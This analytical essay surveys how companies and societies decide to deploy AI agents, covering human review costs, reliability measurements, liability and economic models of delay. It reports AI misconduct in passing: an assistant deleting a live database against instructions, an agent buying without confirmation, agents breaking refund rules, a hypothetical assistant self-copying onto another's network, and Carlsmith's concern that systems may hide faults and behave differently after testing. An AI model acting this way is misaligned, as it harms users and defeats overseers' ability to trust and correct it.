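All these proposals leave some decisions to people, and they have to specify which ones. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, offers a five-level scale for this. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written, and at the third it chooses which functions to run and with what inputs. At the fourth it decides whether to take another step, and at the fifth it writes and runs new code.

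Mitchell and colleagues recommend stopping short of the fifth level of their scale because they find that risks to people increase as people give up more control. However, the scale doesn't measure how much damage a program could do. A system that writes and runs code on an isolated computer may be less dangerous than a third-level system that can make payments. The recommendation also comes late for programming, since Claude Code already writes and runs code, although its users can restrict it.

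Drexler was more optimistic that people could stay involved without slowing the work. He distinguished participation, in which a person does part of the work, from guidance, in which people set objectives and assess results, and monitoring, in which they watch for danger and intervene. He argued that only participation has to delay the work. But his argument was about basic AI research, whose products don't affect the outside world until someone applies them. An office agent that sends a letter has already affected someone by the time a monitor reads it.

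Drexler expected AI applications to take over some kinds of decisions but not others. He accepted that competition would give AI control of missile guidance and financial trading, where speed is often critical. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Even under pressure, a leader can quickly choose from a short list. He therefore expected senior people to keep their authority and to give up little by doing so.

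This is convincing for decisions that are few and important, since removing one meeting a month saves little money. It is less convincing for the many small decisions that follow. Planners used the same way in a company could carry out a strategy through thousands of purchases and messages after the directors had approved it. The company would then have deployed planners even though its directors were still in charge.

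An organisation may be unable to afford a human reviewer even where speed does not matter. Rudolf Rojas, a programme manager and security lead for information technology at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that cuts had left the department without the staff and contractors to keep a person in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He said officials would have to let AI tools do the work "and then report back to us".

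Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and to be monitored continuously. He wanted them to run without a person only in an agency with good risk management, a thorough analysis of its networks and a protected zone to contain the agents. In Drexler's terms, he was giving up participation and keeping guidance and monitoring. His remarks are one official's opinion and don't prove how the department works, but they come from someone responsible for security, who might have been expected to defend human review.

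Such a change could let many more errors through, as a hypothetical office shows. Its AI system handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per case and works eight hours a day, checking everything takes 21 people. If the office keeps only one reviewer, who checks 48 cases a day at random, that person will find about one error every two days, while 19 others take effect in that time. Directing the reviewer to the riskiest cases, as Drexler recommended, would catch more errors, but only if there is a reliable way to identify those cases.

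Other officials at the same conference drew different conclusions. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun. Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration said that his agency uses only specific models so that it can trust their output. His example fits Carlsmith's suggestion that danger can steer buyers towards more limited products, and it suggests that the choice depends on how much an error would harm the agency as well as on its budget.

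### When a tool would win on price and quality

Suppose an advice-only tool in such an office uses $1 of computing power per case, and a worker paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking and carrying out its advice. Each case then costs $11, while an agent does the whole job for $3. If the agent makes one more serious error per 100 cases than the worker with the tool, the tool is cheaper whenever such an error costs the buyer more than $800. If better models reduce the difference to one error per 1,000 cases, that threshold rises to $8,000.

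On these assumptions, buyers would keep using tools for work in which errors are very expensive, but would switch to agents for routine work as agents improve. They would also switch for some dangerous work if the harm fell on other people, so Drexler's case for services is stronger where liability makes the buyer pay for that harm.

A fair comparison would give similar customers the same tasks and the same underlying model, with one version limited to advice and the other free to act. Researchers would have to count the time people spend on review and the later cost of errors, which subscription prices leave out. They would also have to repeat the test as models improved. If the gap in total cost stayed small while agents became faster and more reliable, the prediction that keeping people involved becomes an ever greater disadvantage would be wrong for that kind of work.

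Gray Barrett, the US State Department's acting director of workforce enablement for AI, estimated at the same conference that the department's chatbot saves each staff member about two hours a week, or 5 per cent of a 40-hour week. That is a useful gain from a product that people consult, but it doesn't show how much an agent would have saved on the same work, so it can't settle whether most of the value needs an autonomous planner. Customers' choices would be better evidence, especially if buyers of a product like Claude Code kept it in an advisory mode after they had learned to trust it. These choices would be most informative in fields where the law allows either mode. In drug development, where rules often require human oversight, a preference for tools may only reflect the rules.

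## The case that failures and their costs slow deployment without new rules

Some buyers who want an agent hold back because it fails too often, or because a single failure would cost too much. On this view, unreliable planning systems don't sell, or sell only for work in which mistakes cost little, so wider deployment waits until they improve, without anyone having to forbid them. In the formula for a deployment decision, frequent failures lower p and expensive ones raise C, and companies face both under existing laws.

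Carlsmith supports his comparison with planes that nobody would board by citing the Boeing 737 MAX. After two of the airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, Boeing faced an estimated $20 billion in direct costs and lost tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Losses on that scale give any manufacturer a reason to test. But airlines were already flying the plane when its flaw came to light, and aviation authorities grounded it. The case is therefore good evidence that failure is expensive, but weaker evidence that the costs come early enough to slow deployment.

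Caution can also delay deployment too long. Carlsmith expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are common, and perhaps too safe, because less safe cars that were still safer than human drivers could have replaced them sooner.

### Why adoption trails invention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed this position at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing a method (such as the language model), building products that use it, and adopting those products. They argue that even though invention can be sudden, adoption takes decades because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little productivity from electric generators for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came once owners had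 redesigned their buildings around production lines and retrained their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models are harder to understand, so their behavior outside testing is harder to predict.

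One example is a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly relying on a diagnosis doctors had already made.

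Danger also slows the learning that would make a system reliable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and its losses harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because developers had to show that each version was safe enough before putting many more cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does reliably the "capability-reliability gap" and consider it a major barrier to useful agents.

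This evidence is mixed. Hospitals did deploy the sepsis tool, so it is better evidence of bad testing than of caution about deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that regulation often enforces the slow pace, as when the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. They note that Waymo, a cautious self-driving company, has done better than Cruise and Uber, which they attribute partly to its safety record. But Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Commercial caution and existing law both slow deployment in these industries, and it is difficult to say how much either would slow it alone.

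*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. An agent that could reorganise an office by itself would weaken the analogy with electricity, since people had to redesign factories to use electric power. For now, the companies that buy agents have to do most of the reorganising themselves.

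### When delegation pays

How reliable an agent must be to save money depends on the cost of checking its work. For example, a task might cost $400 when a person does it, while an agent's attempt costs $20 and a check that catches every failure costs $100. If the attempt fails, a person does the task. When a share f of attempts fail, the average cost is 120 + 400f dollars, which is below $400 if f is below 70 per cent. Delegation therefore saves money once the agent succeeds more than 30 per cent of the time.

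If nobody checks the work and each failure costs $5,000 in damage and rework, the average cost is $20 + $5,000f. The agent then has to succeed more than 92.4 per cent of the time.

| Arrangement | Average cost per task | Cheaper than a person above |
|---|---|---|
| Check catches every failure | $120 + $400f | 30% success |
| Check catches nine failures in ten | $120 + $860f | 67.4% success |
| No check | $20 + $5,000f | 92.4% success |

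In the middle row, a reviewer who misses one failure in ten more than doubles the success rate the agent needs.

An agent that passes 92.4 per cent of tasks still needs its work checked. At 95 per cent, a task costs $270 on average unchecked and $140 with the perfect check. Dropping that check saves money only if the agent passes more than about 97.8 per cent of tasks. A company that counts its own losses properly will therefore keep paying for review well after the agent has become better value than a person.

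If the check cost $5 instead of $100, the agent would have to succeed just over 6 per cent of the time for delegation to pay. If the check cost $350 because it meant nearly redoing the work, the agent would have to succeed 92.5 per cent of the time. So companies have most reason to start with work that is cheap to check, such as code that comes with automatic tests, and least reason to start with legal strategy or medical treatment, where a mistake may take years to show.

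### Reliability as measured

The research organisation METR uses more than a hundred software tasks to estimate how long a task AI agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR estimated this horizon at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model's horizon at 80 per cent success was only about 3 hours.

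For an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists task lengths of about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and about 70 minutes at 80 per cent, taken from METR's data file. These two figures give a rough estimate of the success rate for lengths in between. The odds of success rise from 1 to 1 at 12 hours to 4 to 1 at 70 minutes, which is about 3.4 halvings of task length, so each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

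If the $400 task is four hours' work at $100 an hour, Opus 4.6 would complete it about 66 per cent of the time. The same method gives about 76 per cent for Mythos Preview. Both rates are above the 30 per cent needed when a perfect check costs $100, but below the 92.4 per cent needed without a check. At these invented prices, a company should use the agent and have a reviewer check its work.

The estimates are rough. Metavert's 95 per cent interval for the 80 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 is 27 to 170 minutes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the results grow more sensitive to analytical choices as models complete more of the test tasks. Correcting one mistake had cut recent 50 per cent horizons by up to a fifth.

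The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty climbed beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Past growth in the horizon may be a poor guide to how soon agents will reliably handle a full day's work.

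METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Its update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes weaker results on work that needs judgement. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

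The same article suggests this is because developers improve models by rewarding success, which is easiest where a computer can recognise it, as in coding and mathematics. When work is easy to check, buyers can accept a lower success rate and developers can more easily train models to reach a high one. The gap between the kinds of work that agents enter first and other work may therefore grow.

Agents also need more help in real use than their test scores suggest. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The commentator Naam reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of in-house tasks the company's agents could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than prominent forecasts implied. But four months is a short period,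 and staff may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would make the measured growth slower. Naam argues that tests tend to use tidy tasks that can be scored mechanically, while real research is messier.

### Consistency and the price of a good average

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, which buyers need to know. One agent might solve the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time and always fail on the other 20. Another might solve every task four times out of five. Both score 80 per cent, but a company can safely give the first agent the 80 tasks it always solves, while it has to check everything the second one does. If the second agent did a single task five times, it would get it right at least once in 99.97 per cent of cases, but all five times in only 33 per cent.

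Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran each task five times and averaged (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. The first agent above would score 1 and the second 0.36. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 simulated requests to an airline's customer service. They also reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

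Over those 24 months the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Results still varied from one run to the next, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many performed worse when someone reworded an instruction.

Review would cost less if an agent could reliably flag its doubtful answers, because a company could check only those. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate much more closely than earlier models' did. But distinguishing individual successes from failures is a separate skill, and on GAIA the models had made no noticeable progress at it. A company using agents for that kind of work still couldn't rely on them to select the answers that need review.

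Agents also broke rules, most often by charging or refunding the wrong amount. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, citing the paper's appendix, reports violations of medium or high severity on 6 per cent of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 12 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Both rates are too high for unsupervised refunds, though they come from a small simulation in which a language model judged the violations. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models committed fewer violations, and that these were rarely severe. Narayanan and Kapoor are co-authors of the study, so it is not an independent test of their thesis.

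Rabanser and colleagues cite more dramatic failures in real use. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. They also explain why such failures have not stopped sales. Coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. They write that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it works without review.

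Some companies respond to failures more by adding safeguards than by delaying deployment. *Agents in the Wild* (Yang, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by practitioners from firms including Bloomberg and Bayer, describes a common design in finance in which one component plans, another acts and a third verifies. If verification fails, the system falls back on a simpler procedure or a person.

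In other cases, failures and their costs may delay deployment. In *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them*, Ellison (2026) took both percentages from Cisco and named reliability as the constraint. Cisco sells products to these companies, and a new technology usually has more trials than finished projects. Poor reliability could explain the gap, but so could tight budgets or slow procurement.

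### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

The break-even figures apply only if the company pays for all the damage. If it paid only $500 of the $5,000 and strangers bore the rest, it would gain from using the agent unchecked at any success rate above 24 per cent. The cost of failures therefore restrains deployment only to the extent that rules make the company pay for the damage it causes to others.

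If a shop buys an agent to pay its suppliers and the agent sends money to a fraudster, contract law governs what the developer owes the shop. Software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability, so the shop may bear most of the loss. A third party with no contract who is harmed by the mistake can sue for negligence but must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care. The shop might be at fault for setting no limit on payments, the developer for ignoring a known defect, or an employee for giving reckless instructions.

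Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. But it mainly covers injury and property damage, and lawyers have long disputed whether software is a product.

Courts have begun to apply these rules to AI. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 decision in which a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against a chatbot's maker so far as they concerned the app's design. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2025), a federal judge in California let older job applicants proceed as a group with a claim that a vendor's screening software had discriminated against them.

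The two 2025 rulings were preliminary, and neither court had found the company liable. All three cases involved software that talks to people or sorts them, not a system carrying out a long plan. Still, the cases suggest that a company can't escape responsibility simply by blaming the program, and that developers as well as deployers may have to defend themselves in court.

When a planning system causes harm, the victim may struggle to find out whom to sue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and each remaining company's system reports that it stayed within its instructions.

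Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could own property and be sued, and its acts would have legal effect only if they carried a digital certificate. This would help trace contracts and payments, because they are worth little without legal recognition. But an agent can break into a network without a certificate, so a victim such as Hugging Face in July 2026 would still have to identify the intruder.

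Insurance could turn an uncertain loss into a regular cost. An insurer that charged less for agents with spending limits and tested safeguards would reward caution before anything went wrong. In 2025, the insurance firm Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the loss with the company, which may deter a careful company from deploying agents, though one with few assets may go uninsured.

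### Harm that does not return to the seller

Companies respond best to failures that are frequent, quick to appear and easy to trace. Suppose an agent causes a disaster once in a million tasks. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a year has about a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that year, so the agent will almost certainly look safe from the company's own records. Among a hundred such companies, there would be about one disaster a year on average. An insurer covering all of them might notice the pattern, but only after paying for several disasters. If the companies all use the same model, one defect could cause failures at many of them at once, and the insurer would have little warning from past claims.

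Narayanan and Kapoor predict that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". But they describe how clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines once competed by neglecting safety, because the harm fell on workers and customers, who could not easily judge the danger. Regulation ended this by making the companies pay for the harm. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport, where a crash can be traced to its cause, and others to resemble social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products caused.

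Some harms are also hard to anticipate. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that "AI psychosis", which they link to chatbots' excessive agreeableness, took most observers by surprise. The election manipulation that many people had predicted had not materialised. Users tend to enjoy agreement, so the harm it causes is unlikely to show up as falling sales.

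Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the fear that a system might only look safe by arguing that organisations extend trust in stages. An organisation would stop using a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, long before it let the robot run a factory. This process screens out systems that misbehave when little is at stake. Carlsmith argues that a planner with unwanted aims would make fewer visible mistakes as it got better at predicting how people would respond. The record used to justify giving it more responsibility would then become less informative just as the stakes rose.

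An AI system can pass its tests and still misbehave after deployment without any intent to deceive. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it lasted. When he disguised the test by randomising its inputs, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and reproduced faster afterwards. Selecting on test results was enough to produce organisms that were good at the test, and a company that keeps only the agents with clean trial records selects in a similar way.

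Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect lies and build further defences around it. Carlsmith agrees that cruder systems will probably show cruder deception first, giving developers a chance to practise. But he doubts that success with those systems would carry over to much more capable ones, just as a parent who spots a child's lies may still be fooled by a cleverer adult.

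## The dispute over delaying deployment on purpose

Failures and lawsuits lead a company to delay deployment only as long as delay is profitable. Some economists and AI researchers want society to impose a longer delay, because people outside the company would bear much of the damage from a serious failure. Others reply that delay also causes deaths and may leave the technology to less careful developers. People on both sides have put their reasoning into mathematical models, which makes it easier to find the assumptions they disagree on.

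### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster comes, every industry using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of them cannot switch back. Their example is schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less. A company that had replaced its purchasing department with an AI agent would have similar trouble switching back.

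In their model, an industry should switch once

**this year's extra output > μ × λ × η × L**

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. η is the chance that an industry using the new technology cannot switch back when the disaster comes. L is the present value of what an industry that cannot switch back would lose compared with keeping the old technology.

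Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming, μ, starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 quiet years μ falls to 8.4 per cent, and after 40 to 3.3 per cent. As μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, more industries pass the test, starting with those that could do the least damage. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up, because the test depends on μ multiplied by the potential damage. Once μ is small, halving it again allows adoption in industries with far larger potential damage.

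The example assumes that the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, that society discounts the future at 4 per cent, and that half the industries cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Solving their condition for single industries gives these dates:

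| Growth with the new technology | Safest industry: best date for society | Most dangerous industry: best date for society | Most dangerous industry: date its firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 43 | Year 31 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 59 | Year 40 |

Faster growth brings the safest industry's switching date forward. It pushes the most dangerous industry's date back, because a more powerful technology does more damage and because future losses count for almost as much as present ones when they grow nearly as fast as society discounts them. At a 4 per cent discount rate, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent annually has a present value of about $71. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the present value is $500. Switching a year earlier still gains only one year's extra output, so hurrying puts more at risk without gaining much more.

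This result holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed everything the technology produces. If the technology would still be worth having after a disaster, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. An agent that sorts invoices would probably still be worth having, but one that runs a power grid might not.

### Why firms would switch too early

A firm in this model applies the same test but counts only the damage it will bear itself. The last column of the table uses Acemoglu and Lensman's example, in which a firm's damage is the square root of society's. In the safest industry both are 1, so the firm switches at the right date. In the most dangerous industry society loses 5 and the firm about 2.2, so the firm switches more than a decade too early.

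Firms may also switch in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media company, so a very dangerous use might come first. A separate tax for each industry could correct this, but a regulator would need to know a great deal to set the rates. A single tax rate delays everyone without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which industries with limited potential for harm choose freely and the others wait until a set date.

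Other economists have reached similar designs. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes alone are not enough because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what each of them believes. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a contained trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that does best in the worst case when nobody knows how learning will proceed, and recommend a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation. All three proposals amount to staged release, which is much milder than a general halt.

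Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that firms adopt a new technology too early follows partly from their assumption that a firm keeps the whole value of what it produces, so nobody else gains when it switches. If others do gain, as patients would from a vaccine, a firm might adopt the technology too late.

### Restraint as an ordinary choice

A schedule lasting decades is useful only if a society can hold back something profitable. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks societies do this routinely. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy and human cloning. She found it odd that people who would try to design a safe superhuman machine dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious.

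Most of the measures she has in mind are mundane. Funders can move money to safer research, laboratories can agree in advance when to pause a deployment, and legislators can restrict computing power. She doesn't think delay always requires a treaty. People everywhere avoid eating sand without any agreement, because hardly anyone wants to. Similarly, if AI were likely to kill its makers, good information about that risk might be enough to deter them.

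Grace also argues that a delay of a year or two would be worthwhile. Safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020. She doesn't worry much about ignorant regulators, since obstructing something takes less understanding than making it work well. This last argument is the weakest, because a clumsy rule could hold up weather forecasts and safety tests along with dangerous agents, unlike the orderly schedule in the economists' model. Grace says she could go either way on whether to try slowing AI in the near term.

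### Growth against a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a constant yearly risk of human extinction. He asks how long a society should keep running it.

In Jones's model, a society should keep using AI as long as the yearly growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. If growth is 10 per cent and the risk is 1 per cent, the ratio is 10, which is above 6, so the society should go ahead. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when its value reaches 10.

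How long the society should run the AI depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, while at γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With γ = 1, the society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57 per cent richer and would have taken a 4 per cent chance. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio of yearly growth to yearly risk is only 5, and the society should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

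In his second model the whole risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. He calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The figures in the last column are small because infinite wealth adds little to wellbeing. With γ = 2 and Jones's other numbers, a person's wellbeing today is 6 on a scale that cannot exceed 7, so no amount of money can raise it by more than a sixth, while extinction takes away all of it. Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing, because infinite consumption would then justify any gamble short of certain death.

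The acceptable risk is higher if AI also lengthens lives, because people would then be risking years of life to gain more of them. If AI halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. A lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the distant future, widens this difference. At γ = 2 with infinite consumption, it reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent if they double.

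For anyone who accepts a γ of 2 or more, Jones's case for taking large risks depends on medical advances that people cannot get more safely. Grace thinks that narrow AI systems could do a lot to extend life, and Drexler's case for specialised services supports this view. If such systems halved the death rate anyway, both sides of Jones's comparison would include the longer lives. His formula would then give an acceptable risk of about 6 per cent for infinite consumption at γ = 2, down from 30.4 per cent.

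Jones's model also doesn't include the option of waiting while the risk falls. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work can no longer reduce the risk, and to apply his calculation then. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model from *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code and reported that pausing is best in some cases.

### People who cannot wait

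Delaying AI may suit a healthy 25-year-old but deprive an older person of everything it could have offered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his argument on this difference in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper compares launching a superhuman AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. It supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy unless it had more than a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone.

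That figure depends on the assumption that success would mean 1,400 years of life. If it meant 60, the same calculation would give 33 per cent. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom's later models allow for this reluctance, which lengthens the best delay.

Bostrom's calculations also allow for progress in safety. Delay is worthwhile as long as the risk removed by a year of safety work outweighs the deaths that a year's delay would allow. For an initial risk of 20 per cent, his basic assumptions imply a wait of about 1.3 years if safety work removes 90 per cent of the remaining risk each year, because little risk is soon left. The wait rises to about 3.2 years if safety work removes 20 per cent a year. If it removes only 1 per cent, progress is too slow to justify any wait.

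Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social policy do, would therefore shorten the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Both agree on what is in these people's self-interest, but only Bostrom treats self-interest as a guide to policy.

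In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he, at least, doesn't think haste is in his own interest. A larger objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, though extinction would also prevent every later generation. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that a full judgement would have to include other important factors.

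Bostrom opposes delay less than his surgery comparison suggests. He favours developing the system quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers could then study the real system. He and the supporters of staged release are fairly close on this point.

### What can be undone, and what waiting teaches

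In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, irreversible harm is the only reason to delay adoption. If every industry could switch back after a disaster, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive than the old one. This suggests basing the length of the delay on what an agent may do, rather than on which product it is. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster, and nobody can recall a stolen weapon design.

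The effect of learning depends on the model. Suppose quiet years taught society nothing, so that μ stayed at 20 per cent. In the slower-growth example, the safest industry would then wait until year 37 and the most dangerous would never switch. Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in his basic model. If waiting doesn't make the system safer, he would launch at once unless the risk is extremely high. The conclusions differ because people who never go ahead keep an old technology that works well enough in the economists' model, but die of old age in Bostrom's.

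The case for delay also depends on how people learn about harmful uses. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that these uses come to light at the same speed however many industries have adopted the technology, so waiting yields as much information as adopting. They accept that early adoption might instead teach people about misuse, or might add to the danger. Limited internal use of OpenAI's long-running model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, which is some evidence for learning through use. A complete ban would have prevented OpenAI from discovering those failures, but wide release was not needed to find them.

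Years without signs of disaster are less reassuring if, as Carlsmith fears, a system can hide its faults. The calculation that lowers μ from 20 to 8.4 per cent assumes that the danger of a disastrous technology is equally likely to become apparent in any year. If a system could hide its faults until later, society would have to examine the system itself to learn whether it was dangerous.

### Rules that miss, and rivals that don't wait

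Even a delay planned for the right time can go wrong. Bostrom warns that rules may produce paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real danger. A temporary pause could also become permanent, or come so early that people refuse to pause again when it matters. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says legal reactions to new technology are prone to overreach, and warns that procedural burdens may keep agencies from updating outdated rules.

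Rules can also protect the companies already in the market. If compulsory testing costs $5 million, it takes 0.05% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. The large developer may even welcome the rule. *Law Proofing the Future* cites earlier scholarship on agencies that lack expertise and turn to the regulated industry for guidance, which gives established companies a chance to shape the rules they must obey. This is a good objection to a flat fee or an expensive licence, but a weaker one to a tax that rises with use, or to a rule that makes every company in a dangerous industry wait until the same date.

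The objection about rivals applies to every kind of delay. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has a single economy, so nobody can overtake a society that waits. Bostrom notes that in reality a pause might push the work towards less scrupulous developers, less cooperative states or secret military programmes. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, he too asked for companies and countries to coordinate.

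Grace tests this objection with a simple game between two sides. A side spends one unit to build AI, and if it builds alone, it takes ten units from the other. If AI is harmless, each side should build whatever the other does. She then supposes that building AI has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything, whether one side builds or both, and that each side loses ten units if this happens. A side that builds alone now loses one unit on average, so each side should hold back if the other does. But if the other side builds, a side loses six units on average by building too and ten by holding back.

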